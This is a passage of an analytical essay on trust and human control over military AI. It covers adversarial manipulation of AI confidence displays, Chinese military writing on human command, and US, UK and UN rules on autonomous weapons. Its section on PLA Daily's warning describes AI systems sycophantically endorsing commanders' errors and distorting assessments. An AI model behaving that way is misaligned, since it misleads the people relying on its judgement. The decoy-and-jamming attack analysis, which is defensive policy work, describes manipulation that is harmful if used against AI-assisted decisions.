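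One reply to Benk and Sokol is that researchers only need to define calibration more rigorously, using decision theory. They answer that such definitions work only after someone has settled the goals and options. A better reply is that even on large problems, where these aren't settled, people who work with an AI system still have to decide how much weight to give its contributions. A commander who discusses a strike with an AI may question the operation's overall aim, but will still go wrong if the AI has mistaken a hospital for a headquarters and the commander believes it. Calibration is therefore necessary for many large decisions, although it isn't enough for any of them. Armed forces can also choose to delegate mainly small-world tasks, in which the goals and options are already settled, and setting limits in advance is partly meant to do this. Benk and Sokol could accept most of this,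 since they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

Their criticism is harder to dismiss in war, though. If an enemy invents a decoy that nobody has tested the machine against, no one can say how often the machine will be right, so even identification becomes partly a large-world problem.

### How an enemy could exploit displayed confidence

No published experiment seems to have tested an enemy's attack on a confidence display, but the students' behaviour suggests how such an attack might work. They accepted 26% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and 36% of those labelled "highly confident". If an enemy could change the first label to the second, people like these students would accept about ten more of every hundred wrong recommendations.

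Enemy decoys would also make the confidence label inaccurate. Suppose an aircraft marks 100 identifications as highly confident and 90 are right. If the enemy adds 30 decoys that the software misidentifies with high confidence, 90 out of 130 are right, or 69%, but the pilot still takes the label to mean 90%. An enemy that captures an aircraft intact can test decoys on its software until it finds some that the software misidentifies with high confidence.

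Making a machine doubt correct identifications may be easier, since jamming could be enough. The students took longer over low-confidence advice and accepted less of it when it was right, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots often rejected low-confidence advice automatically. Adjustable autonomy could make this attack more effective. If a drop in confidence makes all four aircraft hand their decisions back to the pilot at once, and each decision takes 15 seconds, the pilot won't start on the last one for 45 seconds.

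Designers can limit the damage by basing confidence on sensors that are hard to fool with the same trick, such as a radar and a camera on different aircraft. They can also let low confidence remove an aircraft's permission to fire but never let high confidence alone restore it. An enemy could still use jamming to stop the aircraft from firing, which may lose the battle but wouldn't cause the aircraft to shoot down an airliner. During searches, where mistakes do less harm, it makes more sense to let the aircraft continue and mark its reports as doubtful. Pilots would also need exercises in which some of the most confident labels are wrong, since they learn to believe a display that has always been accurate in training.

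## What Chinese military writers say about trust and human command

Chinese military writers also ask how much to leave to a machine, but they usually treat it as a question about command, asking which decisions a commander must make in person and who answers for the result. They write in the context of "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war shaped by AI and autonomous systems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that bringing AI into operations and strategy has become increasingly central to the intelligentized warfare programme, which is a top priority for Xi Jinping.

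According to 飯田's *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), a Japanese study of the debate, PLA writers expect uncrewed machines to do most of the fighting in a war fought with AI, while people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and direct campaigns. AI and human commanders would make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Few people, such as a pilot directing uncrewed aircraft from a fighter, would then be close enough to the fighting to watch the machines.

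### What PLA Daily can show

Most of the available texts come from *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces and which Xi chairs. Everything in the paper requires institutional authorisation, so its articles are good evidence of the positions the PLA is willing to endorse, but poor evidence of what officers privately believe or how a crew responds to an aircraft's request for permission to fire. An authorised article isn't necessarily an order. The paper also prints essays by officers and academics in a section called "Military Forum".

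Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often articles in the newspaper affirm human command. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and searched the full text of the roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control for Chinese keywords and combinations of nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a person the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". The shares and growth in this table are calculated from his counts.

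| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or uncrewed systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase comes from the paper publishing more about AI. The fairest comparison is with articles that link AI to command, since these would be expected to mention the commander's authority, and Lim reports that they roughly tripled. Writers on AI and command were therefore only slightly more likely to affirm the commander's authority in 2025 than in 2018. Lim's broader point still holds, since enthusiasm for AI has not stopped writers from affirming that authority.

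A keyword search can't reliably distinguish articles that assert a view from articles that only describe one. It might count an article about an American system with a person in the loop as affirming the commander's authority, and it would miss an article that argued for that authority in unusual words. Lim accepts that his numbers measure how often the paper frames the issue in certain ways and can't replace a close reading of each article.

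Lim also found that operational language about commanders and battlefields appeared well over 20 times as often as language about party control. The writers usually argue that nobody can hold an algorithm responsible for a war, not that commanders embody the party's authority. But Lim warns that professional and political arguments are hard to separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's role in professional terms is also defending the officer corps against interference by algorithms or politicians.

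### How much to leave to software

Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the PLA's National Defence University wrote about crewed-uncrewed teaming in PLA Daily in 2023. They describe a commander who has to settle the group's plan, assign tasks and correct deviations while also operating the crewed platform. They argue that doing all of this by hand would overload the commander, which could cause the group's coordination to break down.

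Some Chinese military writers propose putting decision software aboard the crewed platform to assess threats, generate plans and revise them as the battle changes. Control software would recognise the commander's intent, turn it into instructions that uncrewed platforms can follow, and send each platform the ones it needs. The division of tasks between crewed and uncrewed platforms would change with the situation, a form of adjustable autonomy. The commander could then concentrate on high-level decisions and on confirming key events.

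Zhao and Lü take as their model a foreign system that lets an air mission commander manage several drones and prompts the commander for confirmation at key decision points. They write that the system does this without adding to the commander's workload, but they give no figures.

If software referred only one of the twelve decisions a minute in the earlier four-aircraft example, the pilot would need ten seconds instead of two minutes. But as with any supervision by exception, the pilot would never see a mistake that the software had classed as routine.

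Zhao and Lü don't discuss how a commander would discover that the software had misinterpreted an order. Suppose the pilot wants the two forward aircraft to protect a strike by jamming enemy radars, but the software interprets "protect" as attacking the radars. Its instructions will be clear and consistent, and the aircraft will carry them out correctly. The pilot can catch the mistake only by checking the software's interpretation before the aircraft act, which adds to the pilot's supervisory work.

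Zhao and Lü's advice on how much control to give a commander is more convincing. They describe three levels of connection: receiving an uncrewed platform's sensor data, controlling its payload, and controlling both its payload and movements. These correspond roughly to levels 2 to 4 of the five-level ladder described earlier. They argue that a higher level isn't always better. A missile or artillery unit that uses a distant drone to find targets needs the drone's data directly, but should leave the flying to a control station in the rear. Controlling the drone would only distract the unit from its own work.

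They apply the same reasoning to air-defence radar units. Sending a surveillance drone's raw data straight to a radar crew would give them two streams to interpret. It is more efficient for the drone's operators to process the data and send it to a joint centre, which combines it with other information. An air force following this advice would give each person only the controls they have time to use, even if the equipment allowed more.

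The article also acknowledges that uncrewed platforms had little autonomy in 2023 and coped poorly with fast, contested battles. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) describes similar concerns among other Chinese writers, who worry that uncrewed weapons may not respond effectively to new environments, situations or attacks, and who propose teaming as the remedy. People would contribute combat experience, intuition and initiative, while the machines would be cheaper and fearless. Teaming works only while the pilot has time and the link holds, so the uncrewed aircraft would still need limits set in advance.

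Lim finds that the paper describes autonomy as the familiar progression from a person in the loop to on the loop and then out of it. Commanders delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, reported in April 2025 that Chinese writers expect human intervention for strikes, and judged that the PLA's crewed-uncrewed teaming remained rudimentary in practice. In September that year, a parade in Beijing included at least four types of drone that state television described as capable of stealth strikes and autonomous coordination, but the display did not show that pilots can work with them.

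### Why the final decision should stay with a person

A *PLA Daily* article published on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that people should stay in charge because AI lacks self-awareness, works within boundaries set by its algorithms, and can't reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. It said human commanders can adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses in original ways.

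Some of these reasons depend on how good the technology is. The first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA warned that an autonomous aircraft may surprise its operator with a good solution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines lack originality. The argument from responsibility is stronger, because a more capable machine would be no easier to punish or court-martial. But that argument only requires that a person be responsible, not that the person make every decision, since a commander can be responsible for choosing to delegate.

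The article recommends a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". It also recommends having machines analyse data and suggest actions, with commanders making the final decision. Under the first model, the pilot tells a forward aircraft to search an area and the aircraft acts last, so final human authority depends on the limits in the plan and on whether the pilot can still intervene while the aircraft carries it out. That authority is clearer under the second, where the aircraft proposes a target and the pilot decides what to do.

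The article cites autonomous missile defence as an example of a system that typically leaves the final decision to an operator. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that this can provide little protection when crews are poorly prepared to reject the system's wrong identification of a target.

*PLA Daily* was still making the case for human judgement two years later. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a December article on how commanders can meet the challenge of algorithms, credits machines with fast calculation, pattern recognition and handling large amounts of information. It credits people with understanding complex situations, making value judgements and bearing the ultimate responsibility. This division gives identification to the machine as pattern recognition and the decision to shoot to the person as a value judgement, so a pilot whose value judgement is sound will still shoot down an airliner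 that the machine has misidentified.

PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argues that AI lets commanders perceive more, calculate faster and act more precisely, but doesn't remove uncertainty from command. The uncertainty enters every stage of command and becomes harder to see. If detecting a target, identifying it, planning an attack and assigning an aircraft each go right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all four go right only 81% of the time, yet the commander may see a single plan with no sign of that risk.

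Not all Chinese officers emphasise restraint. Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, describes an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal. Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decision-making in real time. Academics writing in the same journal recommended stronger joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

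Zhu's proposal could be compatible with human command if the automated decisions are small, such as which drone should relay a signal. It would be much harder to reconcile if they included firing. The pressure for speed is growing. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that *PLA Daily* urged faster adoption of AI after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The commentary called it the first war in which AI was used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. *PLA Daily*'s *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* (July 2026) also calls for a leap in intelligentized command and control.

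### Too little trust and too much agreement

The most direct complaint about trust appeared in *PLA Daily* on 18 May 2026, a date given by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* describes the article as a rare warning. The *PLA Daily* article reported limited trust in systems and weak coordination between operators and technology in some units. Some units had not studied how their new equipment worked, and others kept theirs locked away as "treasured assets".

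Locking equipment away is disuse, but distrust may not be the cause. An officer who believes a new drone works perfectly may still leave it in storage for fear of having to explain a crash. If that fear is the cause, demonstrating that the drone is reliable will achieve little, and the army would do better to stop punishing officers for losses in training done in good faith. The article did not identify the units or explain how common the problem was, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disuse comes from distrust.

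The article urged commanders to learn more about the technology, use the equipment boldly and train in complicated, high-intensity conditions. Such training is the most useful of the three for calibrating trust, because operators would see the machines fail as well as succeed. Using the equipment boldly, without the other two, would increase reliance whether or not the machines performed well.

Three weeks later, *PLA Daily* warned that people who readily rely on AI are at risk from systems that adjust their answers to please the user, even endorsing obvious errors (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). The newspaper attributed this behavior to how developers train models and to feedback from users. It warned that in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, a sycophantic system could reinforce a commander's prejudices, distort assessments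 to support a choice already made, and ignore alternatives.

An AI adviser's agreement is less informative if the adviser is sycophantic. Suppose a commander choosing between two plans picks the better one 70% of the time, and an independent AI adviser picks it 80% of the time. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If the adviser instead repeats the commander's choice half of the time, whatever its merits, they are right only 78% of the time when they agree. They also agree in 81% of cases instead of 62%, so the commander is reassured more often, on weaker evidence.

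Sycophancy reverses automation bias, because the machine repeats the person's mistake and so appears to confirm it. Asking operators for their own answer first can help against automation bias, but it could make sycophancy worse if the machine is given that answer. A commander would do better to record a choice privately, then ask for the AI's recommendation without revealing that choice.

The warning applies more to a headquarters using generative AI than to the aircraft in a team. Software that classifies a radar contact normally has no access to the pilot's opinion, so it can't adjust its output to match. But if the pilot directed the aircraft through a conversational assistant, a leading question such as "That's a bomber, isn't it?" might produce agreement. Asking "What is it?" would be safer.

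The complaint in May and the warning in June are compatible, because a unit can underuse its drones while its headquarters accepts a language model's output too readily. A general instruction to trust AI more would help the unit but harm the headquarters, and an instruction to trust it less would do the reverse.

### The words for trust and supervision

Chinese has ordinary words for trust (信任) and supervision (监督), but no PLA text appears to combine them in a formula like "trust but supervise", so it would be wrong to present that phrase as Chinese doctrine. Zhao and Lü's article uses neither word. They write about human intervention (人工干预), adjusting or regulating (调控), which here means correcting deviations, and confirmation (确认).

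The scheme they describe is still close to "trust but supervise", since the commander delegates most of the work and confirms the important steps. But their reasons concern workload and speed, not whether the commander trusts the software too much or too little. They want the commander to intervene enough to direct the group well and to have enough assistance not to be overwhelmed.

Civilian researchers in China write about trust more directly. In *新型人机关系下的人机双向信任*, 解 and 周 (2025) use the term 人机互信, or mutual trust between people and machines. They argue that older models covered only people's trust in machines, and that researchers must also consider how machines trust people as machines become able to make decisions. Their model distinguishes a general tendency to trust, the trust each side perceives, and trust expressed in behaviour. Wang and Liu's philosophy paper, *人机“信任”何以可能？*, comes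 closer to linking trust with supervision by making trust depend on human control.

Such ideas could reach the PLA. The paper on mutual trust comes from two researchers at Beihang University, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that helps the armed forces. This link makes the research worth watching, but it is not evidence that the PLA has adopted it.

The PLA usually emphasizes the commander's final authority, but supervision also requires knowledge and time. Zhao and Lü address the need for time by trying to relieve the commander of routine tasks. The complaint in the May article that units haven't studied their equipment concerns knowledge. A commander with full authority but without the knowledge or time to supervise a machine could stop it in theory, but would rarely do so.

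### Whether AI could make up for distrusted commanders

In a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Lim discusses, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul suggested that China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. They also examined thousands of PLA procurement requests and found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support.

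Recent purges make the suggestion more plausible. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. By Lim's account they were the last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. The only remaining members of the seven-member commission are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

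Lim thinks the purges and the turn to AI both reflect the problem of how Xi can control an army whose competence he doubts. Yet Lim finds almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with machines. Since the early years of the AI boom, its writers have said that AI should process information and generate options, and that the commander should decide. He concludes that replacing commanders would go against the PLA's stated position, which is one reason to doubt it would succeed.

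However, the newspaper is weak evidence on this point. If Xi did want software to compensate for generals he distrusts, he probably wouldn't have the military's own paper announce it. The paper also belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so its position can't easily be treated as the army's answer to him. He may agree with that position, or he may find it useful for reassuring officers while he pursues something else.

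The procurement records also don't show whether the army bought decision software because it distrusted its commanders. An army that trusted its commanders completely would still buy it, because commanders have too much information to read. Better evidence of distrust would be software that takes decisions away from commanders, or that reports to their superiors when commanders reject its advice.

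Substitution could also happen without any change in the rules. Suppose an inexperienced commander receives a complete plan from the software, has twenty minutes to approve it and knows that he or she will have to explain a rejection. The commander keeps final authority and responsibility, as *PLA Daily* requires, but the software has in effect made the decision. Lim's keyword count could not detect this, because the wording of the articles would not change.

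Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College, where Zhao and Lü work, built a virtual commander and gave it supreme command in large war games. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. The virtual commander remains confined to a laboratory, and China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The project is evidence of interest in what such a system can do, but it doesn't imply a plan to replace human commanders, since a simulated commander is also useful for training them.

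Lim's stronger objection to substitution is that decision software will take in any falsehoods in the reports it uses. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear have good reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. If a unit has 60 working drones and reports 90, the software may plan for 30 that can't fly. Lim argues that systems using mainly sensor data, such as those for targeting, are much less exposed to this problem.

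They aren't entirely safe, though, because people also write the reports on how well such systems perform. If targeting software made five wrong identifications in an exercise and the unit reported none, commanders elsewhere would trust the software too much. The leadership evidently knows that some reports are false, since disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

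*PLA Daily* often discusses the technical side of data quality. Lim counted nine articles linking AI to data quality, training data or related subjects in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some articles explain that skewed training data can make a model direct fire at secondary targets. References to fabricated data rose from six in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article connecting officers' fear of the purges to the data that military AI depends on.

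He suggests that PLA writers are silent either because they haven't recognised the problem or because they can't publish anything about it. He doesn't claim to know which, but argues that even the second does damage, because an army can't openly debate or train against a problem it can't name. This slightly overstates the case, since the PLA could discuss the problem in classified reports, although writing one about the effect of Xi's purges would also take courage.

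### How different the Western position is

The Chinese statements about human authority closely resemble Western ones, such as the US Air Force's promise about weapons release from its uncrewed wingmen. An American lieutenant colonel argues in *Leadership* (Huitt, 2025) that AI can't replace the critical human factor in leaders' decisions. *PLA Daily* had made almost exactly the same argument six months earlier. Presidents Xi and Biden also agreed in Peru in 2024 that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

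Officials in each country nevertheless present the other country as the greater danger. In March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin was asked about American demands that technology companies allow the military unrestricted use of their AI. He condemned letting AI influence war decisions too much and giving algorithms power over life and death, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. His words match *PLA Daily*'s position, but he was also criticising a rival, so they are not independent evidence of how the PLA uses AI.

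Chinese and Western writers also share some worries. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's rush to adopt tools based on language models could weaken human judgement, a concern similar to *PLA Daily*'s warning about sycophancy. Lushenko found American service members sceptical of human-machine teaming, so limited trust isn't unique to Chinese units. The British think tank RUSI called meaningful human control an inadequate response to the spread and rapid advance of AI in command, a view closer to Zhu's than to Jiang's.

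The two sides differ more clearly in what they publish about their own mistakes. A US Army psychologist publicly criticised the Patriot crews' training, and researchers published how often West Point cadets followed wrong advice. *PLA Daily* reported limited trust without naming a unit or giving a number. The published articles don't show whether Chinese operators trust their machines more or less than American operators do.

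## Rules on human judgement and responsibility for a machine's errors

American officials, like Chinese ones, promise that a person will decide whether to use force, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons is less definite. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, engineers must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

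### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, although the weapon doesn't wait for the operator before firing.

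None of these categories requires a person to approve each shot. Suppose the pilot with four uncrewed aircraft finds a column of three enemy missile launchers on a road and orders one of the rear aircraft to attack them. The column is a specific target group, so the aircraft counts as semi-autonomous even if its software tracks the launchers, decides which to hit first, chooses when to fire and launches three missiles on that single order. It would not count as semi-autonomous if the order were to attack any launcher of that type, because under the directive, a general class of targets is not a specific group. The Air Force's promise that a person will decide on weapons release from its uncrewed wingmen is therefore stricter than the directive, and the Air Force could relax it without breaking the directive.

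Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a panel of three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against equipment rather than people. An uncrewed aircraft that shot down missiles aimed at itself while the pilot supervised would therefore probably be exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic urged the United States to limit such waivers and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

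The directive is more specific about what a supervisor needs. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. The controls must show the machine's status, make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine, and let the operator switch functions off. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from the operator. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or targets change substantially.

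These requirements would have helped the Patriot crews, who were supposed to have "positive human control" but had little training in when to doubt the machine. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of machines per operator. An air force could follow it and still give a pilot more aircraft than anyone has time to check, unless testing before fielding revealed the problem.

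### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The phrase "in the loop" isn't in the 2023 text, which explicitly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. The think tank CSIS had made the same point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and said the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy.

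American targeting doctrine has since adopted the phrase "human in the loop" to describe current systems, in which a human initiates actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon approved the revised doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. If AI initiated attacks in a cockpit, the pilot would move from in the loop to on the loop, and a busy pilot could no longer delay an attack simply by not starting it.

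Some members of Congress want to put supervision into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate language would make it into the final bill. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. That would weaken the existing directive whatever Congress does, because the directive relies heavily on testing.

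### British policy and the talks at the United Nations

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It turns the ethical principles in a 2022 policy into duties for the people who develop and use military AI, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for those duties. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set before the weapon goes into action, so British policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

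Governments have discussed a common rule since 2016 in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group used to speak of "meaningful human control" but now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American word "judgement" with the campaigners' word "control", and "context-appropriate" gives each government about as much freedom as "appropriate" gives the Pentagon, which probably makes the phrase easier to agree on.

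In September 2026 governments agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They scheduled a review conference in Geneva for 16 to 20 November to consider the next steps, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) reports. A shared definition would be useful, but it wouldn't settle how much supervision such weapons need.

### Control in law and trust in engineering

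Lawyers and diplomats usually discuss control of autonomous weapons, while developers discuss trust in them. McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, thinks the difference matters because existing law contains almost no rules on how people must relate to the weapons they operate. The language and habits of both groups are therefore shaping future rules. Developers who talk about trust accept some uncertainty about what a machine will do, and try to match the operator's trust to the machine's abilities. Regulators who talk about control want people to be able to keep the machine's behaviour within tight limits, and hardly mention trust.

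McFarland takes two views of how trust relates to control from research on organisations. In the first, they are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee more can control them less. In the second, they complement each other. Both can be true of the same aircraft. A pilot who trusts its identifications will check them less, so trust replaces some control. But the pilot may trust it to choose its own course only because it can't leave its assigned area, so control also supports trust.

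He proposes that the law set limits without prescribing how a machine stays within them. Designers would then make sure that operators need to trust the machine only inside those limits. For example, the law might require the aircraft to attack only on a marked stretch of road and within ten minutes of the pilot's order, and the pilot would trust its software to choose the approach and the moment.

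Limits of place and time work well because the aircraft can usually check them against a map and a clock. The most important limit, that the aircraft must not attack civilians, works less well. The aircraft can obey it only if it can tell a lorry from a launcher, so the pilot has to trust it to apply a rule that was meant to limit the need for trust. McFarland accepts that lawmakers would have to specify limits in terms that suit the way people trust machines. One way might be to set a maximum rate of wrong identifications in stated conditions, which engineers could test and pilots could understand.

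### Whether human control is still the right demand

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a weapon's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a responsible person. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded it for years, but some military writers now think it is the wrong thing to demand.

Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill wrote for RUSI in 2022 that insisting on meaningful human control is "no longer an adequate response" to the spread and rapid advance of AI. They argue that more oversight of the technology won't prevent its misuse, because misuse also depends on the organisation around it. Commanders need training and experience in judging an AI system's inputs, process and outputs, as well as trust in the purpose it serves. Balis and O'Neill consider trust at the organisational level the hardest to achieve and arguably the most important. They would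 therefore change training, careers and headquarters instead of adding controls.

Patriot's history supports Balis and O'Neill on organisation, since the Army's training and staffing did much to make the crews' control ineffective. But they set legal and ethical questions aside, and they write about AI that helps commanders decide, not weapons that select targets. An army could reorganise its headquarters as they suggest and still insist on human control over its missiles. Their paper also builds on a report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company with a commercial interest in armed forces trusting AI.

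Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They object that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. In the Australian doctrine they use, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is the narrower job of making sure subordinates carry out orders. As machines become more autonomous, the person's role shifts from control towards command. As in mission command, the commander sets the purpose, acceptable risk and constraints, but also monitors progress, so some supervision remains.

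In the example, the pilot might order the aircraft to stop enemy launchers from threatening a strike, with little risk to civilians, and leave it to find the launchers. This would save the pilot time, but the aircraft would select its own targets. Under Directive 3000.09, it would become an autonomous weapon and need senior approval, so "command" would change what the machine may do as well as what we call the pilot's job.

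Replacing control with command also creates a legal difficulty. Military commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine can't commit a crime, so this doctrine may not cover a commander whose subordinates are all machines. Hepworth and colleagues recognise that machines are imperfect subordinates, since they rate several principles of mission command as applying to machines only in some contexts.

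Defenders of human control can reply that it never required micromanagement. McFarland quotes a 2021 summary of the UN discussions, in which the chairperson wrote that effective human control need not be direct or manual and might consist of limits on the weapon and where people use it. On that reading, the pilot can control the aircraft without directing most of its actions, and much of meaningful human command is the same as human control. The two ideas then differ mainly on whether the machine may infer from the commander's purpose which targets to attack.

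Human control can still be required even if, as Balis and O'Neill argue, it isn't enough. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses meaningful human control as one remedy, alongside constraints on a system's design and oversight throughout its life.

Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. He was concerned in part that AI shortens the time between identifying and striking a target. If he is right, dropping the demand for human control because people no longer have time to exercise it would make the problem he describes the accepted standard.

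Defenders of rules requiring human judgement still need to explain what a person can usefully do in the time available. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school during the 2026 war with Iran. The school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Neither report establishes that AI chose the target. The Pentagon says a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. If that was true of this strike, the person's approval didn't protect the school. If the data was outdated, checking the label against the same data again would have helped little.

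### The responsibility gap

Suppose the column of launchers scatters after the pilot orders the attack. The aircraft arrives, misidentifies a civilian fuel lorry as a launcher and destroys it, killing the driver. Just Security discusses a similar case in which a brigade chooses a tank formation as the target, but the formation breaks up before a swarm of drones reaches it. It is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to hunt for the individual tanks, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then violated the laws of war.

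The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a *responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally blame people for harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. The engineers didn't write a rule telling the aircraft to attack fuel lorries. Its software learned from examples and then behaved in a way that neither they nor the pilot could predict, and the pilot may have had no time to intervene. Blaming the aircraft makes no sense because it isn't a moral agent, so it seems that nobody is to blame. Wang and Liu (2026), in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible*, report that Matthias thought the gap comes from the way such systems learn and adapt, not from a temporary lag in regulation.

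However, people can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance of it. If tests find one wrong identification in a thousand and the air force expects to make 2,000 attacks, the officials who approve the aircraft should expect about two wrong strikes. They can fairly be asked why they accepted that risk, even though they can't know that this driver will die. The gap is therefore widest when no reasonable test would have revealed the weakness.

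Human pilots also hit the wrong vehicles, and often nobody is guilty of a crime, because an honest and reasonable mistake generally isn't a war crime. The state remains responsible for its forces' violations of the laws of war, even if no individual is to blame.

Responsibility can also disappear because too many people share it. Wang and Liu list designers, engineers, data scientists, companies, users and regulators, and argue that when no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm, each person can pass the blame to another. The American practice of buying aircraft and software under separate contracts makes it easier to shift blame. If the lorry was hard to identify because of both a poor camera and badly chosen training data, each company can blame the other.

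A machine's choice of target doesn't always create a gap in responsibility, though. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation cited by Outlook India, operators directed the drone to the station, where its AI selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. If that account is correct, the operators should clearly answer for the deaths because they sent a weapon to a petrol station, and it matters little which object the software picked there.

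### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on somebody who had no real chance to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand is a plausible example.

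The pilot could easily become another. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". This leaves out the company that trained the software. Whether the pilot deserves blame for the lorry depends on what happened before the strike.

| What happened before the strike | Who could have prevented it | Whether the pilot deserves blame |
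|---|---|---|
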